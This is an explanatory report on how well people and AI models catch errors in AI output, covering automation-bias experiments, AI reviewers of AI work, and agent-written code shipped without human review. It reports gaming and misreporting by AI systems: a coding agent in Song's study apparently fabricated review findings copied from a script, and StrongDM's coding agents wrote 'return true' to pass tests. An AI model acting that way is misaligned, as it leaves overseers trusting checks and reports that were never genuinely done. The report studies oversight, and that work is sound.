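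The retrieved paragraphs worked well, but a search can miss relevant text. For answers that summarised or combined several parts of an article, people with the full text scored somewhat higher than those with the retrieved paragraphs, though the difference may have been due to chance.

### Changing only the label

Experts might check AI output better than crowdworkers do, and people might be just as careless with a colleague's work as with AI's. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested both possibilities with 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, they wanted to see whether people can rely on the standard reassurance that a human will check the AI's work.

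Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list of which answers were right, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The teacher could work out the fair mark by counting the right answers. Some teachers saw four right answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggested 5 was too harsh, while the others saw only one, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers also told teachers, at random, that either a colleague or an algorithm had suggested the 5. The teachers then gave their own marks.

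The researchers measured how far each teacher's mark was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged was 3 points off. When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers were off by an average of about 1.4 points if it was labelled as a colleague's and 1.6 if it was labelled as an algorithm's. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the algorithm label increased the distance by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the suggestion was too lenient, the label made no clear difference.

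Teachers deferred more to the AI than to a colleague, but only when the mark was harsh. The effect of labelling a mark as the AI's rather than a colleague's was much smaller than the error that remained under either label. Even when the harsh mark came from a colleague and the right answers were listed, teachers' final marks were on average nearly a point and a half from the fair mark. People check each other's work badly too, as studies of scientific peer review have also found.

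The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. These are the people a school might choose to supervise an AI system. But the differences between groups were uncertain, and Goulas and colleagues advise caution about them. They also attribute much of the effect to teachers seeing the strict AI as competent. That explanation is less convincing, because they asked about competence only after the teachers had given their marks, and on average teachers rated the human grader as more competent in both versions.

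People can also trust AI too little. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that participants gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. But the same participants made less effort when the AI was confident.

### Do people lose the skill?

Catalini and colleagues warned that firms that automate routine work will end up with fewer people able to check it. The best evidence on existing experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI systems can mark possible growths on the live video. The same doctors also work without AI, so researchers can see whether their unaided performance changes.

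*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that introduced AI in late 2021 but switched it off on some days. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before and 22.4% of the 648 after.

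The six-point fall is large, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The study was a before-and-after comparison, so something else might have changed at the same time. For example, the later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, though the result held after adjustment for age and sex. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which can affect how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed the same.

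A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured the share of examinations with at least one growth of 5 mm or more. Among experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. Among inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, but the before and after rates were almost the same once adjusted for differences between patients.

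Both results may be right. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. They also mention a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls that result reassuring, but doctors may improve over three years for other reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

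If the loss is real but temporary, it matters most when people switch between working with and without AI, for example when an auditor lets AI read most files and personally checks a sample. The loss would not necessarily make the overall result worse. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that such trials may overstate the benefit, because the doctors in the comparison group may have got worse at working without AI.

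### When an AI drafts the list of hazards

In the experiments with emissions figures, news articles and school marks, the material given to reviewers contained the error. Someone reviewing a safety analysis must also notice what is missing. A hazard analysis lists the ways a system could harm people, such as a care robot unexpectedly moving its arm near someone with dementia. Before the robot is in use, nobody can be sure that the list is complete.

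Engineers now use language models to draft lists of hazards. In tests from 2023 and 2024, 64% of one model's responses contained something useful, and experts had to correct about half of the unsafe actions that ChatGPT-4 identified. Newer models probably do better. Siddique (2026) collects these test results in *The Competence Shadow* but is more worried about how the draft affects the engineer who reads it. The "competence shadow" is the narrowing of that engineer's thinking to the kinds of hazard the AI has listed.

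The model has four mechanisms. Each reduces the person's chance of finding a hazard that the AI missed, and each has a value between 0 and 1, where 1 means no reduction:

- **Framing (α).** The AI's categories make other kinds of hazard harder to think of. Assumed value: 0.8.
- **Attention (β).** The person spends most of the time verifying what is on the list. Siddique estimates that this takes 60–70% of the effort, and assumes that 0.3 remains for finding what is missing.
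- **Self-doubt (η).** The person thinks of a new hazard but drops it because the AI didn't mention it. Assumed value: 0.7.
- **Time pressure (γ).** Managers see how fast the AI works and shorten the schedule. Assumed value: 0.6.

Nobody has measured any of these values in safety engineering, and Siddique presents them as illustrations.

Suppose a robot has 100 hazards. Siddique assumes that an engineer working alone would find 85% of them (q_h) and the AI 65% (q_AI). If the engineer reads the AI's list first, the share found is

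Q = q_AI + (1 − q_AI) · α · β · η · γ · q_h.

The AI finds 65 hazards and the engineer keeps them all. For each of the other 35, the engineer's chance of finding it falls from 85% to 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.85, or about 8.6%. That adds 3 hazards, for a total of 68, which is 17 fewer than the engineer would have found without AI.

Now suppose that the engineer makes a list without seeing the AI's, and then merges the two. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss only 0.15 × 0.35, or about 5%, and the merged list would have 95 hazards. Siddique allows for correlated errors with the formula

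Q = 1 − ρ · s − (1 − ρ)(1 − q_h)(1 − q_AI),

where ρ is the strength of the correlation and s is the chance of a shared blind spot. With assumed values of 0.3 and 0.4, the merged list has 84 hazards, still 16 more than when the engineer read the AI's list first.

The model covers two other ways of dividing the work. In one, the engineer does all the safety reasoning and the AI only formats and cross-references it. In the other, the engineer makes a list first and then asks the AI for gaps. With one engineer in each case, the formulas give:

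| Order of work | Formula | Hazards found |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer reviews the AI's list | q_AI + (1 − q_AI)αβηγq_h | 68% |
| Both work separately, then merge | 1 − ρs − (1 − ρ)(1 − q_h)(1 − q_AI) | 84% |
| AI does only supporting tasks | q_h(1 − εδ) | 84% |
| Engineer first, then AI looks for gaps | q_h + (1 − q_h)a(1 − r)q_AI | 90% |

In the third row, ε is the chance that safety reasoning ends up in the AI's share of the work (0.03) and δ is the fraction of hazards this affects (0.5). In the last row, a is the share of the AI's suggestions that the engineer accepts (0.7) and r is how far the engineer's list restricts the AI's search (0.3). These values are also assumed.

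Siddique's comparison gives 88% for separate work, but it compares three engineers working separately with one who reviews the AI's list. Three engineers reviewing the AI's list would find 73% of hazards. Merging lists never removes a hazard, so separate work can't find only 84% if the engineer alone finds 85%. The formula for separate work also leaves out time pressure. With the milder time-pressure value of 0.85 that Siddique suggests for this case, the figure would be 81%.

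The result also depends heavily on how good the AI is. According to the model's formula, reading the AI's list first does no harm once the AI alone finds about 84% of the hazards (the paper prints 74%, which doesn't follow from the formula). An AI that found 90% would bring the total to 91%, better than the engineer alone. The model counts only the hazards found, so it ignores the time engineers lose to false alarms.

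A person who reads the AI's list first may think of fewer new hazards, but the size of the effect is unknown. To measure it, researchers would have to give engineers the same system to analyse and vary when they read the AI's list, as Siddique proposes. In the meantime, a safety assessor has reason to ask how a team produced its list, because the finished analysis may not show whether the team thought hard about what could go wrong or only tidied up the AI's draft.

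### What reduces the bias

The obvious remedy is to have people judge before they see the AI's answer. Siddique cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which steps that forced people to think for themselves significantly reduced their reliance on AI. But a purchasing manager who reads all 261 answers before opening the AI's report saves no time. The manager could instead pick the ten answers that matter most for payroll data and decide what evidence would settle each one before reading the report.

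Giving people evidence instead of a verdict also helps. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, showing people retrieved paragraphs cut the time they took by more than a quarter without reducing the share of wrong answers they caught. If the AI gives an opinion, it could argue both for and against the answer. Irons and colleagues report that this has shown promise in other studies, though it may not completely remove over-reliance on the AI. They also cite a study in which people trusted an AI less and judged more accurately when it expressed uncertainty in the first person.

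Reviewers should not have to do extra work when they object. Beck and colleagues suggest, but did not test, having one group judge the output and another correct it, so that nobody saves effort by accepting an error. The bonus they offered had no clear effect, but it was small and only one person in ten could win it, so a larger or more certain reward might work better.

Unlike these measures, planted errors can show an organisation how well its own reviewers are doing. For example, a customer could secretly change some answers in a batch of questionnaires and count how many of the changes its reviewers catch. Beck and colleagues propose scattering such tests through the work, which might also keep reviewers alert. The method tests reviewers only on the kinds of error somebody thought to plant, and somebody has to remove all the planted errors afterwards.

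### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Providers must also enable these people to remain aware of what the article calls automation bias, a possible tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output.

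These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems, but an amendment postponed it to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The high-risk category includes AI that grades students, like the supposed algorithm in the Greek experiment, but generally not AI that reviews code or security questionnaires.

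The Act's awareness requirement is modest, since it does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A provider could meet it with a clear warning in the manual and never learn whether the warning worked. The teachers who knew most about technology were, if anything, more likely to let the AI's harsh mark stand. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* raises the possibility that a human overseer mainly persuades people to trust the system.

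The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. In most cases, nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, though both still start from a match the AI proposed.

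## Experiments on AI models that review AI output

When two people have to confirm a machine's match, the second helps only by noticing what the first missed. The same is true of two AI reviewers. Researchers can test whether a second AI reviewer helps by planting errors, as they did with people, and recording which errors each reviewer finds.

### How many errors get past two reviewers

Suppose two reviewers read the same work and each misses a share q of the errors. If their misses are unrelated, the second reviewer misses a share q of whatever the first one left, so q² of the errors get past both. If they always miss the same errors, the second reviewer adds nothing and the share stays at q. The correlation of their misses, ρ, is 0 in the one case and 1 in the other, and in general

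share missed by both = q² + ρ · q(1 − q).

If there are 1,000 errors and each reviewer misses 30% of them (q = 0.3), one reviewer alone leaves 300. A second reviewer cuts that to 90 if the two reviewers' misses are unrelated, but only to 195 if the correlation between them (ρ) is 0.5. A customer could therefore do better with a less accurate second reviewer if its misses are less correlated with the first's. One that misses 40% of errors, independently of the first, would leave 0.3 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 120.

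Two models that learned the same false fact will both accept it, which is the usual reason to expect their misses to correlate. Misses also correlate because some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose any reviewer misses 10% of the easy errors and 50% of the hard ones, and the 1,000 errors are split evenly between the two kinds. Each reviewer still misses 30% overall. Even if the two reviewers have nothing in common, both will miss 5 easy errors and 125 hard ones, for a total of 130 and a ρ of about 0.19. The hardest errors, such as the payroll firm's false answer about its server, are ones that no reviewer can find in the text.

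### A test with 150 planted errors

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether a model from another company finds errors that the producing model misses. A model, Claude Opus 4.6 according to Song's logs, wrote 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten scripts for talks. It then planted five errors in each, 150 in all. The five were a false fact, a contradiction, a failure to allow for the setting in which people would use the work, no way to recover when something went wrong, and a missing function.

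Song then had models review the artifacts under ten conditions. In four, the reviewer was Claude, either in the conversation where it had written the artifact or in a new session. In the other six, it was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 or one of two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some reviewers also saw the original request, which served as a specification. The models reviewed every artifact three times under each condition, for a total of 900 sessions.

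In the table, precision is the share of reported problems that matched a planted error. F1 combines recall and precision into one score that is low if either is low.

| Reviewer | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, with the request | 38.4% | 28.6% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4, artifact only | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, artifact only | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude, new session, artifact only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
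| Claude, same conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, artifact only | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the request | 24.9% | 30.6% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the request | 20.0% | 35.1% | 24.0% |
| Claude, new session, with the request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Claude, same conversation, second pass | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

On average, no reviewer found more than 40% of the errors in a session. Song compared every other condition with a baseline in which Claude read only the artifact in a new session. The only statistically significant difference in F1 was that Claude did worse when Song asked it, in the same conversation, to check again for anything it had missed, as chatbot users often do. Moving the review to a new session, which Song's earlier work had recommended, raised F1 by 1.5 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

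In the main result, two reviews by Claude in new sessions together matched 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%), while one such review plus one by GPT-5.4 matched 85 (56.7%). The gain was 14 points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22). All of these reviewers saw only the artifact. Adding a review by Gemini 2.5 Pro to the second pair raised the total to only 87.

These counts allow a rough estimate of ρ. For reviewers who miss different shares, q₁ and q₂, the formula becomes q₁q₂ + ρ√(q₁(1 − q₁)q₂(1 − q₂)). Claude missed 94 of the errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86, so if their misses had been unrelated, they would have missed about 54 in common. They missed 65 in common, which gives a ρ of about 0.31. For two reviews by Claude, Song's counts imply a ρ of at least 0.35, and 0.54 for one pair of runs. The two companies' models therefore seem to differ from each other slightly more than one model differs from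 itself, but the pairing behind the 0.31 was among the most favourable available.

### A different model or a better one?

GPT-5.4 matched 64 errors in one review, as many as Claude matched in two. The mixed pair may therefore have done well because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer, rather than because the pair combined two different models. Song could make a fairer comparison, with two reviews by GPT-5.4, on 29 artifacts. The mixed pair matched 82 of the 145 errors in those artifacts and the two GPT-5.4 reviews matched 76, a difference of 4 percentage points that could easily be due to chance.

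Separating the two explanations would require also running the experiment with the models' roles swapped. If the difference between producer and reviewer is what matters, a mixed pair should still do better than a same-model pair when GPT-5.4 writes the artifacts and Claude reviews them. Song recommends a design of this kind, which varies producer and reviewer independently.

Which reviewers did better seemed to depend on the kind of work. On tutorials, all six outside conditions had a higher F1 than all four Claude conditions. On code, Claude in a new session did better than every outside reviewer. Outside reviewers also raised false alarms about features or tools that they said did not exist, perhaps because the producer had learned about them and the reviewers had not. Such objections made up about 7% of their unmatched reports, according to a keyword count.

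The records behind Claude's reviews are weak. Song ran these sessions through a coding agent that wrote the results into files and kept no raw output. In one set of 30 sessions, 92% of the reported problems appear word for word in the script that created the files, so the agent may have made them up without reviewing anything. Song found this in an audit and excluded the set, along with 14 failed sessions of the other models, but nobody can check the remaining Claude records in the same way. GPT-5.4 ran in a tool that could read files, and Song has no record of whether those files included the answers. None of GPT-5.4's reports mention the answers.

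An automatic matcher counted a report as finding a planted error if it scored at least two points. The matcher gave up to three points for the right place, up to four for shared keywords and one for the right type of error, so a reviewer could get credit for flagging the right line for the wrong reason. The keywords were mostly Korean, but in the first run Claude wrote 20 of its 30 new-session reviews in English. The matcher may therefore have missed some of the errors Claude found, which would exaggerate the mixed pair's advantage. It also counted genuine faults that nobody had planted as false alarms, so the precision figures are probably too low.

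Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, found a similar difficulty in a pilot with 100 programming problems. The same group of AI reviewers had a false-alarm rate about 40 percentage points higher on one collection of supposedly correct programs than on another. Some of the supposedly correct programs may have been incorrect, though the reviewers' instructions may also have suited one collection better.

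A more basic limit is that the errors were planted. If Claude writes a false sentence by mistake, a second copy of Claude will probably make the same mistake and accept it. But a sentence that Claude falsifies on instruction is one it can already identify as false, so a fresh copy has a fair chance of catching it. The experiment may well understate how many errors a producer and a reviewer share when they are the same model, as when a supplier and a customer both subscribe to the most popular one.

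### Do stronger models make the same mistakes?

The best-known measurement of shared mistakes uses errors that models made when answering questions on their own. In 2025, Kim and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 models, largely on multiple-choice tests. Song reports that on one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models guessing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Errors were more highly correlated among larger and more accurate models.

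Agreement on a wrong answer is different from the formula's ρ, which concerns whether two reviewers miss the same error. It still matters in practice, because a customer who asks two models for the correct figure and gets the same one from both will naturally take the agreement as confirmation.

The models in that comparison are now old, but Song's reviewers are from early 2026. Song measured the overlap between two reviews by dividing the number of errors found in both by the number found in at least one. Two reviews by Claude, each in a new session, overlapped by 52% on average, Claude and GPT-5.4 by 46%, and Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 37%. These figures are consistent with the estimates of ρ but are harder to interpret, because overlap also drops when one reviewer finds fewer errors, as Flash did.

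Catalini and colleagues claimed that AI reviewers share the blind spots of AI producers and so give false confidence. On this evidence, the blind spots overlap partly. A second model is worth having, but two models that each miss 10% of errors will usually let through more than the 1% expected if their misses were independent. If the correlation between their misses (ρ) were 0.3, they would let through 3.7%.

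### Self-preference

A model that grades work, or chooses between versions of it, can also favour its own work. This self-preference is hard to measure. Suppose a model compares 100 of its own texts with 100 by another author, without being told who wrote which, and picks its own 65 times. The model could be biased, or its texts could be better. Researchers therefore need an outside measure of quality, such as pairs that human graders found equally good, where an impartial judge would pick each author's text about half the time. They should also show every pair in both orders, since the order alone can change a model's choice.

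Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that models recognise and favour their own writing. Epoch AI found this November that current models preferred their own output to better human work.

Some apparent self-preference may be correlated error. A model that has learned the wrong date for a treaty, say 1951, will write that date and later approve it. A tester could distinguish the two by showing the model another author's text with the same wrong date. If the model accepts the date there too, it has learned the fact wrongly, and the remedy is to give it a source to check against. If it rejects the date only in the other author's text, it is favouring its own work, and a grader from another company should help.

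This matters most where a score has consequences and no answer key exists. For example, a supplier might gain a few points for a familiar writing style if it drafts its answers with the same model that grades them for the Valid-AI-ted badge.

### When the reviewer trusts its tools

AI reviewers increasingly work with other software. Those that review code often use a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it and reports what it finds. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested how AI reviewers respond when the analyser is wrong. The language models behaved in a way that resembles automation bias in people.

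The experiment used pairs of functions from real C and C++ programs, one with a security flaw and one in which programmers had fixed it. The fix is often a guard, a check that must come before a risky operation. For example, a guard can check that text fits into the memory set aside for it. Models audited each function with different notes from the analyser, or with none. Some notes were true. Others were fabricated and described a missing guard as present or an existing guard as missing. Eleven model configurations from four vendors carried out 16,572 audits on 916 pairs.

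True notes raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points, which could be chance. Compared with true notes about the same operations, false assurances cut the detection of flaws by 11 points for one model and by 13 to 19 points for four of seven others. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy and often raised it, because the model looked for the guard and found it. Across seven new models, false assurances shifted verdicts toward their claims by 16 points more than false alarms did, with a 95% confidence interval of 10 to 24 points.

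The models had the whole function in front of them, so they could have checked every note. They could also read code well enough. In a preliminary test, Liu and Gao examined 337 statements that a model had made about the structure of programs and found none of them wrong. The models had trouble deciding what to check. A reviewer has a reason to investigate after a warning, but may take an assurance as a sign that somebody has already checked.

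A checklist did not help either. In another preliminary test, on a tiny sample of 30 pairs of functions, one model judged both functions correctly in 10 pairs. It got 11 pairs right with the analyser's facts, but only 5 or 6 when Liu and Gao turned those facts into a list of points to settle. The model was more likely to call a function safe after working through the list.

Telling the model to be careful did not reliably help. The best instruction, which presented assurances as claims to verify, raised accuracy by 18 points at first but did not do so on new data. Having the model check each note against the code in a separate step, then showing it which notes had failed, worked better. On 300 new pairs, this recovered 12 points of accuracy under false assurances and did not reduce accuracy when the notes were true. A second model gained about half as much, and that gain could be due to chance.

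Liu and Gao fabricated the false notes, so these figures measure how much harm a wrong assurance does, not how often analysers give one. They also tested single functions, and a reviewer with the whole program and permission to run it might notice more. Still, much of what an auditor receives is assurances, such as certificates and yes answers on questionnaires. An AI reviewer that can test these assurances probably needs a separate instruction to do so.

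### Where AI reviewers beat people

These results don't mean that people would do better. The crowdworkers who checked emissions figures missed most of the errors that they could catch only by understanding the rules, and recent models have done much better on comparable tasks.

In a 2008 study, 607 reviewers read reports of clinical trials in which researchers had hidden methodological errors, and found about 27% of them. In October 2026, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California gave the same test to 15 language models. The weakest model found 53% of the errors and the strongest, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96%, according to Geekweek Interia's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* The models' average review times ranged from 1.4 to 16.3 minutes.

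The models might have seen the 2008 papers in training, so the team prepared a second set from trials published in 2026, with the same 14 types of error. Opus 5.5 found up to 99% of the errors in the newer papers, so memory is unlikely to explain its score. Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, marked the reviews without knowing who had written them (Гоменюк, 2026, *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*). Opus 5 might have favoured Opus 5.5, a closely related model, but the markers had a fixed answer key, which leaves much less room for such bias than a general question about which review is better.

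The human score calls for more caution because the 2008 reviewers did not know that the papers contained planted errors. They were also doing a normal review, which includes judging whether the study is worth publishing. People whose only job was to find mistakes would surely have found more than 27%, though it is hard to believe they would have reached 96%.

In the blog post *Is AI review better than human review?*, the bioinformatician Heng Li (2026) agrees that spotting errors is a strength of AI but thinks the study's test has little in common with ordinary review in the life sciences, where authors must answer every comment and a long list of small complaints does harm. This is a fair objection to using the result as evidence about peer review. It matters less for a customer who only wants to know whether a report contains mistakes, provided that the real ones aren't hard to find among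 false alarms.

Yesil (2026), in *AI Spotters Catch Radiology Text Errors in Seconds*, reports a similar result on a narrower task. A general-purpose model caught internal errors in the text of radiology reports almost ten times faster than radiologists did, and with higher recall. Internal errors are those a reader can find without the scan, such as a report describing the left kidney in one paragraph and the right one in the next. As in the clinical-trial test, the model would miss a false statement that fitted the rest of the text.

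AI models have improved very quickly at finding errors in AI output and research papers. In 2024, *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* reported that the best models found few of the errors in AI answers and did much worse than people. In 2025, no model scored above about 21% on *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, a test with 91 real errors from 83 published papers, each serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. By August 2026, AI agents had become adept at finding faults in papers that had stood for decades, according to Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature*. Nobody planted those faults, so this partly addresses the worry about artificial tests, but nobody has a list of the faults the agents missed.

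Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tracked the same progress in economics in *Verifying the Verifiers*. They had used AI to generate 1,000 papers on the effects of government policies and could not afford to have people read them all, so they built a benchmark to find out which AI reviewers they could trust. Early reasoning models, some eighteen months before, had found about 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99% on papers with a single error each. The lowest cost of finding half of the errors fell by a factor of about 90 within a year.

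At 99% recall, correlated misses matter much less. A reviewer with that recall misses 10 of 1,000 errors. A second one would cut this to about 5 if the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0.5, and to nearly zero if their misses are independent. For the kinds of errors in the benchmark, a customer might reasonably skip the second model and spend the money on checking whether the data behind the paper exist.

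Two of Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's other findings count against using such a reviewer without human checks. Recall fell when a paper contained more than one error, as bad papers generally do. The models' confidence scores were also too poorly calibrated to identify which papers a person needed to check. If the scores were well calibrated, judgements made with 95% confidence would be right about 95% of the time, and an organisation could send its staff only the papers the model was unsure about. Without good calibration, staff have to pick papers at random or read them all.

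## Software shipped without required human code review

Some software teams have stopped requiring a person to read code before it goes into a product. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can read and comment on before somebody merges it into the main version. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which three quarters of projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, required such a review for every contribution. Reviewers look for defects and learn what their colleagues are changing, so a team that drops the requirement needs other ways to do both.

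### OpenAI's million lines

In August 2025, a small team at OpenAI began building an internal product under a rule that no person would write any of the code. Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote all of it, including tests and documentation. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that five months later the product had about a million lines of code and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Three engineers did most of this work, though the team later grew to seven. At 300 lines an hour, reading the finished code once would take about 3,300 hours, which is more hours than three people work in five months.

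A typical change goes through these steps:

1. An engineer describes the task in a prompt, and Codex writes the code.
2. Codex starts a separate copy of the application with the change in it. It operates the screens, takes screenshots and reads the logs, which record what the program did and how long it took. If the engineer asked for the service to start in under 800 milliseconds, Codex can measure whether it does.
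3. If the task was to fix a bug, Codex records one video of the bug and another of the application working after the fix.
4. Codex reviews its own change and asks other agents to review it too. It answers their comments and revises the code until they are all satisfied.
5. Codex often merges the change itself. People may review it first, but they don't have to.

Codex can run the application to find out what the software does, while the customer's AI in the payroll example had to rely on a description.

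The agents' approval is weaker evidence because it depends on what the team told them to ignore. In a later podcast interview, Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, Lopopolo says that the coding agent at first gave in to every review comment, so some changes never settled. The team then told the reviewing agents to favour merging and leave out low-priority problems, and it allowed the coding agent to postpone or dispute comments.

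The team also lets few problems hold up a merge. When a test fails only some of the time, the agents often run it again later instead of waiting for a repair. Lopopolo argues that this is sensible when agents produce far more than people can attend to, because mistakes are easy to correct and waiting holds up too much work. That is true of a broken button in an internal product, but a later correction would not undo the harm if payroll software had already leaked employees' bank details.

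People at OpenAI still do some review, despite the podcast's subtitle, "0% human review". Lopopolo says that they mostly read code after the merge, and that a sample of it shows them where the agents are struggling. In practice, then, the AI decides on each change, but a person must approve a quick test of the application before each release.

### How taste becomes a rule

The engineers enforce their preferences with linters, programs that check code against fixed rules. For example, the team wants each part of the product built in layers, from data types up to the screens that users see, with each layer depending on others in only one direction. A linter rejects any change that breaks this order, and its error message includes the engineers' instructions to Codex for fixing the problem. Other rules limit file size or set naming conventions.

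Many rules start with a failure. In the interview, Lopopolo gives the example of an alert caused by a missing timeout, the limit on how long a program waits for another computer to respond. An engineer asks Codex to add the timeout and to write into the team's reliability guide that every network call needs one. Reviewing agents can then look for missing timeouts in later changes. If written guidance doesn't work well enough, the team turns it into a linter.

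Codex also copies patterns from the existing code, including bad ones. The engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". Now background agents look for code that breaks the rules and propose fixes, most of which a person can review in under a minute.

This supports part of the taste argument, since the engineers state a preference once and machines apply it to every line. But somebody first had to notice the missing timeout, which is checking, and the rule covers only that kind of failure. A linter can find every network call without a timeout, but it can't determine whether five seconds is long enough for a bank transfer. One interviewer raised the opposite worry, that a rule written after one incident will apply where it should have had an exception.

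### What the OpenAI team does not know

Lopopolo writes that the team does not know whether the structure of a wholly AI-written program will stay coherent over several years, or where human judgement helps most. He also warns against assuming that the method will work elsewhere without similar investment. The team started with no existing code and makes a desktop application, which is easier to hold back for testing than an online service updated throughout the day.

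The engineers have lost some of the knowledge that reviewing gave them. Lopopolo admits he has often lost track of the state of the code, and the team meets for 45 minutes every day, largely to share what has changed.

Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, raises a more basic objection in *Harness Engineering* (2026). She writes that the measures OpenAI describes mostly keep the code tidy and maintainable, and that OpenAI doesn't explain how the team verifies that the software does what it should. She also notes that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. Her objection is slightly too strong, because Codex does operate the application to test its changes. But somebody still has to decide what the right behaviour is, and at OpenAI people do this by turning users' feedback into criteria that a change must meet.

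The later interview gives figures on speed but none on errors. Each engineer's output rose from about 3.5 pull requests a day in December to between five and ten in January, after a new model came out. The first dozen users had performance problems, a small failure of code that AI had both written and reviewed.

### StrongDM's hidden scenarios

StrongDM sells software that controls which employees can use which of a company's systems. In July 2025 it set up a team of three with stricter rules than OpenAI's. People must not write or review code (McCarthy, 2026, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*). The team calls the result a software factory.

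It began with ordinary tests, which run a piece of the software and compare the result with the right answer. For example, a test might check whether Ana in the finance department may open the payroll database, where the right answer is yes. An agent that only has to pass this test can write code that returns yes for everyone. McCarthy reports that agents took this kind of shortcut, writing "return true" instead of working out the answer. Adding more tests helps only to a point, because an agent that can see the tests can write code to fit them. It can also change the tests, since they are stored with the code.

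The team therefore wrote scenarios, which describe how somebody would use the whole product. One might describe an employee who joins the finance department, gains access to the payroll database, then moves to sales and loses that access. The team usually hides the scenarios from the coding agents. McCarthy compares them to a holdout set, the data that machine-learning researchers keep out of training and use later to test the model.

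Some of StrongDM's software contains AI agents of its own, which may respond differently each time, so the team could not simply compare each result with one right answer. It uses a score called satisfaction instead:

satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user / all runs observed.

A language model does at least part of the judging. McCarthy does not say whether it is the same model that writes the code.

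An average like this can hide a serious fault. If the software goes through 200 scenarios ten times each and fails 10 of the 2,000 runs, it scores 99.5%. Those failures might be scattered at random, or they might all come from one scenario in which the software never removes a dismissed employee's access. The score is the same in both cases, but the software would be much more dangerous in the second.

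Hiding the scenarios also helps less over time. If the agents keep revising their code until the score rises, each new score gives them some information about the scenarios. Machine-learning researchers have this problem when they reuse test sets too often, and the usual remedy is to keep writing new ones.

### Copies of other companies' services

StrongDM's product has to work with services such as Slack, Google Drive and Okta, which manages logins. The team built working copies of six services so it could run thousands of scenarios an hour without exceeding the real services' usage limits. The copies also let the team try out failures that would be dangerous on a live system.

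The programmer Simon Willison visited the team in October 2025. *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) describes how agents built each copy of a service from its public documentation. The team then aimed to make popular client libraries, the code programmers use to communicate with a service, work perfectly with the copy. Because these libraries already worked with the real service, they are a useful outside check on whether the agents understood the documentation.

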